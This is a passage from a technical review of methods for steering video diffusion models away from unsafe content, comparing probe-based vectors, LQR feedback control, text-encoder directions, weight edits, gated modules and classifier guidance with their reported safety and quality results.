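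This is plausible and fits the weak results of linear probes for actions and physical events on clean latents. Work on image models also supports the other half of the argument, that hidden states are better organised. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) describes earlier findings on the narrowest layer of an image denoiser, where one direction has the same meaning in different images and several directions can be added together.

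A simple model of denoising makes the explanation more concrete. Wang, Belkin and Wang (2026), in *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models*, approximate the denoiser at high noise using the main directions along which images vary. If images have variance ν along one of these directions, the denoiser keeps a share

ν / (ν + σ²)

of any displacement along it, where σ is the ratio of noise to signal. At t = 0.1, σ is 9. A direction with a variance of 1 keeps about 1% of the displacement, and one with a variance of 1,000 keeps 93%.

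So a denoiser removes pushes that look like noise and keeps pushes along the directions in which real images vary most, such as overall brightness. If the same is true of video latents, it could explain both observed failures. A weak push along a badly estimated direction would mostly disappear, while a strong one would leave its brightness and colour components and produce frames of a single colour.

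That is a good reason not to steer the noisy latent in this way, but it doesn't rule out reading safety with a weighted sum or intervening on the model's input in some other way. In their own tests on images, Wang and colleagues correct the noisy image at high noise levels with a term that, unlike a constant vector, depends on the image's current content. They also steer the activations at later steps, so their results don't show how much the correction achieves by itself.

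### Reading and steering come apart in other models

A feature can be readable even when steering with it fails, and the clearest example comes from video models. In Wan 2.1, Kneifl and colleagues could predict the left-right component of a ball's rolling direction from hidden states averaged over all tokens, with an R² of 0.85. But when they steered with one pooled vector, weak steering had no effect and strong steering degraded the video before the ball changed course. Kundu and colleagues found the same pattern in the noisy latent. By their reasoning, rolling direction would not be linearly accessible in Wan's hidden states, but the R² of 0.85 shows that it is.

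On 52 starting seeds that normally gave a left-rolling ball, adding a separate vector for each token made the ball roll right in 45% of cases for Wan, 35% for CogVideoX-1.5 and 31% for Open-Sora 2.0. Prompting for a right-rolling ball worked in 30%, 1.7% and 4% of cases. Reversing the vectors never produced a right-rolling ball, so the effect depended on the vectors' direction and not just on disturbing the model. Steering also had side effects. With the reversed vectors, only a third of Open-Sora's balls still rolled clearly left, and the tracker couldn't classify the rest.

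Kneifl and colleagues think the uniform vector fails because of averaging. The ball covers only a few tokens, so the average over all of them keeps about 3% of the squared length of the per-token signal. If a feature has the same vector in a share f of the tokens and is zero elsewhere, replacing every token's vector with the average keeps a share f of the total squared length. Steering harder to compensate mainly shifts the background, which smears or pans. They also mention another possible reason, the massive activations that Cheng and colleagues describe.

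Kundu and colleagues' uniform vector improved safety, which suggests that it changes something about the whole scene, or something that later blocks can apply where needed. It may help less with harms confined to a small object. Safety gains for each category would show whether it does, but the paper reports only totals.

When a difference-in-means vector fails, another constant vector might still work at the same site. Meral and colleagues tested how much of the improvement from reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards higher-scoring outputs, they could reproduce by adding fixed vectors to the original model's block outputs. On Wan2.1-1.3B, vectors equal to the average change in activations between the original and trained models recovered 59.3% of the gain in a score that predicts human preference. Vectors fitted to reproduce the trained model's predictions recovered 111.9%.

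The gap was wider for an image model trained to render text correctly, at 21.5% for the average change against 94.4% for the fitted vectors. The part of the fitted vectors perpendicular to the average change kept 96% of their effect, so the averages had missed nearly all of what produced it. In the same task, two fits from different starting points worked about equally well, although the cosine between them was only 0.33. Several different vectors can therefore steer successfully, and calling one of them "the" direction for a feature goes too far. These experiments concerned quality and text, and they used a vector in every block, so they are only indirect evidence about safety.

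Steering can also succeed for the wrong reason. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is a language model that answers questions about images. *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (2026) reports that a linear probe predicted vertical position from its activations with 94% accuracy, although the model answered correctly only 59% of the time. An intervention along the vertical direction raised the model's accuracy to 79%. But the gain was just as large when the image was a blank grey rectangle, so it didn't come from making better use of the image. For depth, adding the difference in means moved the answers the wrong way.

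Another test is to remove a direction and see whether the model's behaviour changes. In a language model, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that removing a probe's truth direction changed behaviour on 18.1% of statements. The paper then split the activations into 16,384 features and removed 16 at a time. Removing the 16 best aligned with the probe changed behaviour on 6.8% of statements, and removing 16 chosen for both alignment and influence on the output changed it on 12.1%. Kundu and colleagues add their direction but never remove it, so they show that Wan responds to the vector but not whether Wan uses that direction without steering.

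### A control that isolates the site

Kundu and colleagues tested two of the four combinations of site and type of vector:

| | Same vector everywhere | Separate value at each position |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, block 15 | Works | Not tested |
| Noisy latent | Not tested | Fails |

Testing the other two combinations of site and vector would separate the effect of the site from the effect of the vector. For the noisy latent, this means averaging each of the 16 channels over the clip, taking the difference in means, and adding the resulting 16 numbers at every position. For the hidden states, it means taking the difference in means without pooling, which gives 14,040 separate vectors. If steering with these unpooled vectors also fails at block 15, the lack of pooling probably explains most of the failure in the latent.

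Pushing the latent uniformly, by adding the same numbers to every patch, shifts every token entering the first block by the same vector, because a linear map turns each patch into a token. An experimenter could instead add that vector directly to the tokens and leave the sampler's latent unchanged. Comparing the two interventions would show whether the damage comes from the transformer's response or from the pushes that build up in the latent.

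Everything else should match as far as possible:

- Use the same 500 calibration videos, the same binary labels and the plain difference in means at both sites, with the sign checked at every step.
- Run each version with and without rescaling. In the latent, the rescaling should restore each channel's size from before the push, so that the noise level stays right.
- Choose strengths by their side effects. For example, raise λ at each site until VideoAlign prefers the steered version of harmless videos only 45% of the time, then compare safety rates. Several values between 5 and 25 are needed for the latent.
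- Include a random vector and a reversed one at the same strength. In Meral and colleagues' tests on SD3.5-M, random vectors of matching size lowered a preference score by 4.7 points where the fitted ones raised it by 1.4.
- Report the held-out AUC of a tuned probe at each site alongside the steering results.

The comparison also needs a case in which steering the latent should work. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) set such a check in advance for its attempt to steer a language model's reasoning. Steering at the point where the model gives its answer should have changed the answer, but it changed none of 400, so the paper reported the steering test as uninterpretable.

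Brightness would serve as such a check for video. The experimenter labels the calibration videos as brighter or darker than the median, finds a direction with the same code, and adds it to the latent. If the videos don't get brighter, the method is at fault, and its failure to steer safety isn't evidence against the latent. If steering with a uniform vector at several strengths changes brightness but not safety, that is good evidence that constant vectors in the latent can't steer safety in this model.

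These tests take little compute. Kundu and colleagues report that their whole procedure for a 1.3-billion-parameter model, with roughly 1,500 generated videos, takes under 24 hours on one GPU. At that rate, each new condition of 500 videos would take at most eight hours, and a dozen would take about four days.

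## Choosing how to steer when the latent has no usable linear direction

If a well-tuned probe detects no linear signal for safety in a model's latent, and the steering test with constant vectors also fails, adding one fixed vector to that latent is unlikely to work as a safety control, but other options remain.

A nonlinear classifier might still detect unsafe content in the latent, as Khatri and Prabhu's classifiers do for adult clips. An operator willing to refuse requests can use one to stop unsafe generations without steering. Steering matters to someone who wants a harmless video instead of a refusal, or who is releasing a model that people will run without a monitor. The steering correction could vary with the position, the denoising step or the video, or act outside the latent.

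### Feedback from the hidden states

A fixed steering vector pushes every video equally hard, including one that is already safe. Hong, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering of Video Generation Models via Reduced-Order Linear Optimal Control*, adjust the push to the video. Their method, LA-LQR, is based on the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard tool in control engineering that keeps a system near a target using small corrections. (The "latent" in its full name, latent activation LQR, is a compressed copy of the hidden states, not the video latent.)

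On Wan2.1-14B, the method has five steps:

1. Write 20 pairs of prompts that differ only in one unsafe feature, such as nudity, and record the hidden states for both versions.
2. Subtract the unsafe hidden states from the safe ones and find 64 directions that capture most of the differences. A matrix P then reduces the 87.9 million numbers x at each block to 64 coordinates, z = Px.
3. Measure how a small change in z at one block, and a small correction u, affect z at the next block: δz_next ≈ A·δz + B·u.
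4. From A and B, calculate a matrix K for each block and step that minimises a total cost. The cost rises with the distance from the target and with the size of the corrections.
5. During generation, compute z at every block and apply u = (β* − v·z)·Kv, where v is the average safe-minus-unsafe direction in the 64 coordinates and β* is the target value of v·z.

Without the reduction to 64 coordinates, the matrix A for a single block would take up more than 30 petabytes.

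If the target is 10, a video with a reading of 4 gets a correction six times as large as one with a reading of 9. A video with a reading of 14 is already safer than the target, but its correction is negative and pushes it back towards the target. Applying only positive corrections would avoid this.

At a given block and step, Kv is the same for every video and only its multiplier changes, so LA-LQR still requires a linear direction for safety in the hidden states. It wouldn't help with a feature like the earlier "same or differ" example, where a correction that fixes one unsafe case is wrong for another.

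In their main safety tests, Hong and colleagues read the hidden states but add u to the text vectors that cross-attention uses. They also made a scene redder by adding corrections to the video tokens, but this was more prone to oversteering and visual artefacts.

The method assumes that the 64 directions capture the feature and that A stays about the same from prompt to prompt. Hong and colleagues found that the directions capture a large share of the differences in most blocks and steps. But 20 pairs can span at most 20 directions at any one block and step, so a high share on the same pairs isn't surprising, and new pairs would be a better test.

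To test the second assumption, they calculated A for 20 prompts and found that the matrices resembled one another far more than random matrices do. This test is easy to pass because each block adds its output to its input. When neighbouring blocks share the same 64 directions, A is the identity matrix plus the block's own contribution, so two such matrices will look alike even if the contributions differ a lot. A more convincing test would apply a correction of the size used in steering and compare the predicted change in z with the actual one.

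The safety results are good. GPT-4o judged whether each video contained the unwanted content:

| Category, Wan2.1-14B | Unsteered | LA-LQR |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright and trademarks | 71.0% | 37.0% |
| Pornography | 50.0% | 9.5% |
| Gore | 42.0% | 14.0% |
| Public figures | 10.5% | 3.0% |
| Dangerous sequences of actions | 10.9% | 7.3% |
| Average | 36.9% | 14.6% |

Some categories are small. The change for dangerous sequences seems to be from six of 55 videos to four. On HunyuanVideo-1.5, another open-weight model, the average fell from 31.5% to 12.2%.

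Hong and colleagues call LA-LQR minimally invasive. Its corrections are small, but they can still change the video noticeably. To measure this, the researchers had GPT-4o describe the steered and unsteered videos, then scored how similar the descriptions were. On Wan, LA-LQR averaged 0.61, while three competing methods scored between 0.67 and 0.83. Some of the loss in similarity is unavoidable, since removing more unsafe content changes more of the video.

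Loss of motion is another warning sign. In HunyuanVideo's animal-abuse category, the share of clips with large-scale movement fell from 96% to 59%. A nearly still clip also scores well on the main reported quality metric, which measures whether the subject looks the same throughout.

The tests used versions of the models that need only four denoising steps. A 50-step model would need many more matrices, and each set of 64 directions already takes up about 11 gigabytes. The settings list only one random seed. The tests are worth repeating with other seeds, because the directions have a separate value for every token position and the starting noise influences the layout of a scene. Each category also has its own prompt pairs, so a general safety control would have to combine several controllers.

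### A direction in the text encoder

The text encoder runs before denoising starts, so a correction there doesn't depend on how the latent is organised. In *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) find a safety direction in a language model and transfer it to the video model's text encoder, so they don't need to run the video model on unsafe prompts to find it.

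They start with 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts. For each prompt, they average the language model's final-layer token vectors, and the mean safe-minus-unsafe difference gives a direction v_s. The text encoder uses different coordinates, so they run 27,000 harmless texts through both models and fit a map T from one set of vectors to the other. The transferred direction is

v_t = β·‖v_s‖ · T(v_s)/‖T(v_s)‖

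where β is the ratio of the typical vector lengths in the two models. During generation, they add α·v_t to every token vector from the text encoder.

This works only if the two models arrange meanings in similar ways and a map T fitted to harmless text also holds for the difference between safe and unsafe text. If harmless captions hardly vary along the direction from safe to unsafe text, they provide little information about how T should map that direction.

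Poppi and colleagues tested the method on Wan2.2 with 286 prompts covering pornography, violence, gore, disturbing content and illegal activities. They counted a video as unsafe if either of two image classifiers, NudeNet for nudity and Q16 for broader harms, flagged any of four frames. When they used a direction from Llama 3.1 and a map restricted to be close to a rotation, the unsafe rate fell from about 0.75 at α = −3 to about 0.07 at α = 5. This drop overstates the improvement over the unmodified model (α = 0), because α = −3 steers towards unsafe content.

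Their image experiments show why a random vector is an essential control. On Flux1-Schnell, the transferred direction cut the unsafe rate from 0.307 to 0.038, while a random vector cut it only to 0.281. But on Z-Image-Turbo, a random vector cut the rate from 0.304 to 0.171. The transferred direction cut it to 0.002 but made image quality much worse, raising the FID from 31.7 to 73.5.

For video, Poppi and colleagues also measured the effect on 300 harmless prompts. The match between prompt and video stayed fairly stable, declining slightly at the highest strengths.

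Changing the text vectors adds almost no computation per video, but it may not remove unsafe content that comes from an input image or that the model tends to add to harmless-looking scenes. A low unsafe rate on explicit prompts and a higher one on indirect prompts would suggest this problem.

### Removing a direction from the weights

An edit to the weights becomes part of the model, so nothing extra runs during generation. In *Video Unlearning via Low-Rank Refusal Vector*, Facchiano, Saravalle and colleagues (2025) build such an edit from only five pairs of inputs. Each input is a prompt with an image, and the two inputs in a pair differ only in the unwanted concept. The refusal vector r is the average unsafe-minus-safe difference in a layer's activations.

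They then remove part of each activation x along r, scaled to length 1 as r̂:

x′ = x − λ(x·r̂)r̂

If r̂ = (1, 0) and λ = 1, the edit changes an activation of (3, 2) to (0, 2) and leaves (0, 2) unchanged. Subtracting (3, 0) from every activation would instead change (0, 2) to (−3, 2). The edit leaves harmless videos unchanged only if their activations have no component along r̂, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

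The next layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, so replacing W with W(I − λr̂r̂ᵀ) has the same effect as first subtracting λr̂r̂ᵀx from x. Facchiano and colleagues make this replacement in three blocks of Open-Sora 2.0.

To protect unrelated content, the method first projects r onto 100 dimensions intended to capture the unwanted concept but not the variation among neutral prompts. The edit still removes only one direction from each layer. Five pairs give at most four independent differences once their average is subtracted, so most of the 100 dimensions must come from something other than the unwanted concept, unless the calculation treats tokens as separate examples.

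On Open-Sora, with GPT-4 as the judge, the share of gory videos fell from 74.9% to 5.3% and the share of pornographic ones from 44.7% to 13.4%. Across five categories, the average fell from 49% to 13%.

The method did much worse when Hong and colleagues tried it on other models. The average violation rate fell only from 36.9% to 36.3% on Wan2.1-14B, and it rose from 31.5% to 32.6% on HunyuanVideo-1.5. They explain that they had to keep the edit weak because stronger settings often caused severe visual artefacts. Their version of a competing method may not be the best possible one, and these models don't take the images that helped define the vector on Open-Sora. Even so, success on one model is little reason to expect success on another. Facchiano and colleagues also remove only one concept at a time.

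### A trained correction with a gate

*CleanVideo* belongs with the weight edits only loosely. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CleanVideo*, leave the original weights alone and insert small trained modules between the transformer's layers. Each module changes a token's hidden state h as follows:

h′ = h + Rᵀ(g ⊙ (Ah + b − Rh))

R picks out a few coordinates of h (4 for CogVideoX-2B and 12 for the larger models), and Ah + b gives their target values. The gate g has entries between 0 and 1 that set how much of the change to apply, and ⊙ is coordinate-wise multiplication.

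The gate is the product of three numbers: one computed from the hidden state and the prompt, one from the denoising step, and one from the prompt alone. If all three are 0.9, the gate is 0.73. If the prompt-only number then drops to 0.05, the gate falls to 0.04. The correction can therefore act on some tokens and steps and leave others nearly unchanged, which a fixed vector can't do.

Liao and colleagues train the modules on pairs of prompts such as "naked woman swimming" and "woman in swimsuit swimming". With the module active, the model's prediction for the first prompt should match the original model's prediction for the second. The training also keeps the gate low on 300 harmless prompts, 200 of which are close to the concept.

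The table gives the share of videos in which NudeNet found nudity in at least one frame. The Ring-A-Bell prompts use indirect wording to get past safety measures.

| Model | SafeSora, original | SafeSora, CleanVideo | Ring-A-Bell, original | Ring-A-Bell, CleanVideo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-2B | 20.3% | 1.7% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| CogVideoX-5B | 20.4% | 2.6% | 39.9% | 6.4% |
| HunyuanVideo | 26.8% | 7.5% | 61.6% | 7.9% |

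The gate seems to matter, since removing it on HunyuanVideo raised the SafeSora rate from 7.5% to 14.2%. On harmless prompts, most of the 16 quality scores for CogVideoX-2B changed little, although the score for human actions fell from 0.94 to 0.90. Generation took about 9% longer.

Liao and colleagues also attacked the protected model with methods that try to recover the erased concept. On 100 prompts that reliably produced nudity, the unsafe rate was 22% under one attack, compared with 47% for the original model, and 28% under another, compared with 61%. These tests left the module in place, but anyone who can edit the code can delete it.

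The method suits concepts with an obvious harmless substitute, such as clothes for nudity. The right substitute for a deepfake or a hateful stereotype is much less clear. If the method fails, it will probably alter clothing, bodies or actions in harmless videos, so these need checking separately from overall quality.

### Following a classifier's gradient

If a nonlinear classifier can detect unsafe content in the noisy latent, its gradient can also serve as a correction. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the latent raises the classifier's log probability of "safe" fastest. Classifier guidance adds it to the predicted velocity at each step:

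v′ = v + s·((1 − t)/t)·∇ log p(safe | x_t)

where s sets the strength. The factor (1 − t)/t is 9 at t = 0.1 and 1 at t = 0.5. By Bayes' rule, if the model and the classifier were both exact, setting s = 1 would produce the model's usual range of videos with the unsafe ones left out.

For a linear classifier with weights w, the gradient is (1 − p)·w, where p is the probability of "safe". The correction varies in size, but its direction is fixed. A nonlinear classifier can give a different direction for each latent. In the "same or differ" example, let "differ" be the unsafe label and (a − b)² the classifier's unsafe score. The gradient of this score is (2(a − b), −2(a − b)), and moving against a quarter of it gives:

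| Starting point | Gradient | New point |
|---|---|---|
| (+1, −1) | (4, −4) | (0, 0) |
| (−1, +1) | (−4, 4) | (0, 0) |
| (+1, +1) | (0, 0) | (+1, +1) |

One rule moves the two unsafe points in opposite directions and leaves the safe one alone.

Kundu and colleagues suggest a nonlinear version of supervised PCA for cases where safety isn't linearly encoded. They note that this method would need an extra step to turn its result back into a change in the activations. A gradient with respect to the latent avoids this step because it is already in the latent's coordinates.

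The classifier has to work on noisy latents. Khatri and Prabhu trained their classifiers on clean latents, so these may not work on noisy ones. We could instead apply the classifier to the model's running estimate of the clean latent, but computing an exact gradient would then require backpropagating through the whole transformer, which takes much more compute and memory.

A more serious problem is that the gradient can change any feature the classifier responds to, including features unrelated to safety. If the classifier's output depends partly on which website a clip came from, guidance will make videos look more like those from the website that supplied the harmless clips. Guidance can also make tiny changes that alter the classifier's output without changing the content. In both cases the classifier's score improves, but the videos are no safer when rated by people or an independent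 classifier.

Negative prompting provides some indirect evidence for video. If the model is accurate, Bayes' rule also gives

v_prompted − v_unprompted = ((1 − t)/t)·∇ log p(prompt | x_t)

so the model already contains an implicit classifier for anything a prompt can describe. Negative prompting puts the unwanted concept in place of the empty prompt in the guidance formula, which pushes the latent against this gradient. In the tests by Liao and colleagues, it barely helped. Nudity on SafeSora prompts went from 20.3% to 22.7% for CogVideoX-2B and from 26.8% to 24.6% for HunyuanVideo.

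VideoEraser, another method they tested, did better, at 10.8% and 14.4%. It pushes the noisy latent away from the concept with a strength that adapts across steps and frames, but it also edits the prompt's embeddings, so the guidance may not account for all of the improvement. Neither method uses a trained safety classifier, and these results are weak evidence of how well one would work.

### Changing the autoencoder

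A semantic autoencoder, such as VideoRAE or V-RAE, might provide the linear direction that an ordinary latent lacks. This option requires by far the most compute, because a video model has to be trained or retrained to generate in the new latent.

A small experiment could show whether training a generator is worth considering. It would involve encoding a few hundred clips labelled safe or unsafe, subtracting the mean unsafe latent from the mean safe latent, adding the difference to the clean latents of new unsafe clips, and decoding the results. If the decoded videos are no safer, or are badly distorted, a good probe score on the same latents isn't a reason to train a generator. Success would be encouraging but not conclusive, because the generator might still remove or distort the same shift during denoising.

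### Which option to try first

| Option | Access needed | Compute | Effect on harmless prompts | Who judges safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LA-LQR | Hidden states and text vectors | 319 small matrices per concept for a four-step Wan | Safety tests used harmful prompts | GPT-4o |
| Cross-model direction | Text encoder | 27,000 short texts through two models, then almost nothing | Slight loss of prompt match at high strength | NudeNet and Q16 |
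| Refusal vector | Weights | A few example inputs, then nothing | Shown mainly in examples | GPT-4 |
| CleanVideo | Hidden states, and gradients for training | Training on 800 prompts, then 9% more time | Small losses on most quality scores | NudeNet |
| Classifier gradient | Noisy latent and a classifier | A gradient at every step | Unknown | Needs a judge other than the guiding classifier |
| Semantic autoencoder | Full training set-up | A new or retrained generator | Unknown | No safety test yet |

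The published safety rates don't reliably rank the methods, because the studies use different models, prompts and judges. For example, SAFREE, which removes unsafe directions from text embeddings, cut nudity on HunyuanVideo from 26.8% to 15.2% in tests by Liao and colleagues. When Hong and colleagues tested it on HunyuanVideo 1.5, they found sexual content in 45.5% of videos, compared with 43.8% without SAFREE.

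A prompt filter is a useful baseline because it needs no access to the model's internals. When Kundu and colleagues put one in front of Wan2.1-1.3B, the safety rate rose from 0.52 to 0.67 on SafeSora prompts and from 0.42 to 0.61 on adversarial ones. The gain was larger on the adversarial prompts, although they describe the filter as collapsing under attack. Steering with their fixed hidden-state vector did better than the filter on both sets, so it is the other baseline to beat.

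For an existing text-to-video model, the cross-model direction is the sensible first choice because it takes little compute and its effect on harmless prompts is easy to measure. If it misses unsafe content that doesn't come from the prompt's wording, a gated module like CleanVideo's is the better choice for a narrow, visible concept such as nudity. LA-LQR makes more sense when a fixed hidden-state vector works but changes some videos too much, and when training a module isn't practical.

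Classifier gradients are worth trying when linear methods fail at every site and a classifier is accurate on noisy latents. The semantic autoencoder is realistic only for a team that already plans to train a new generator. Users of an open-weight model can reverse any direction that suppresses unsafe content, so steering protects mainly against accidental harm and casual misuse.
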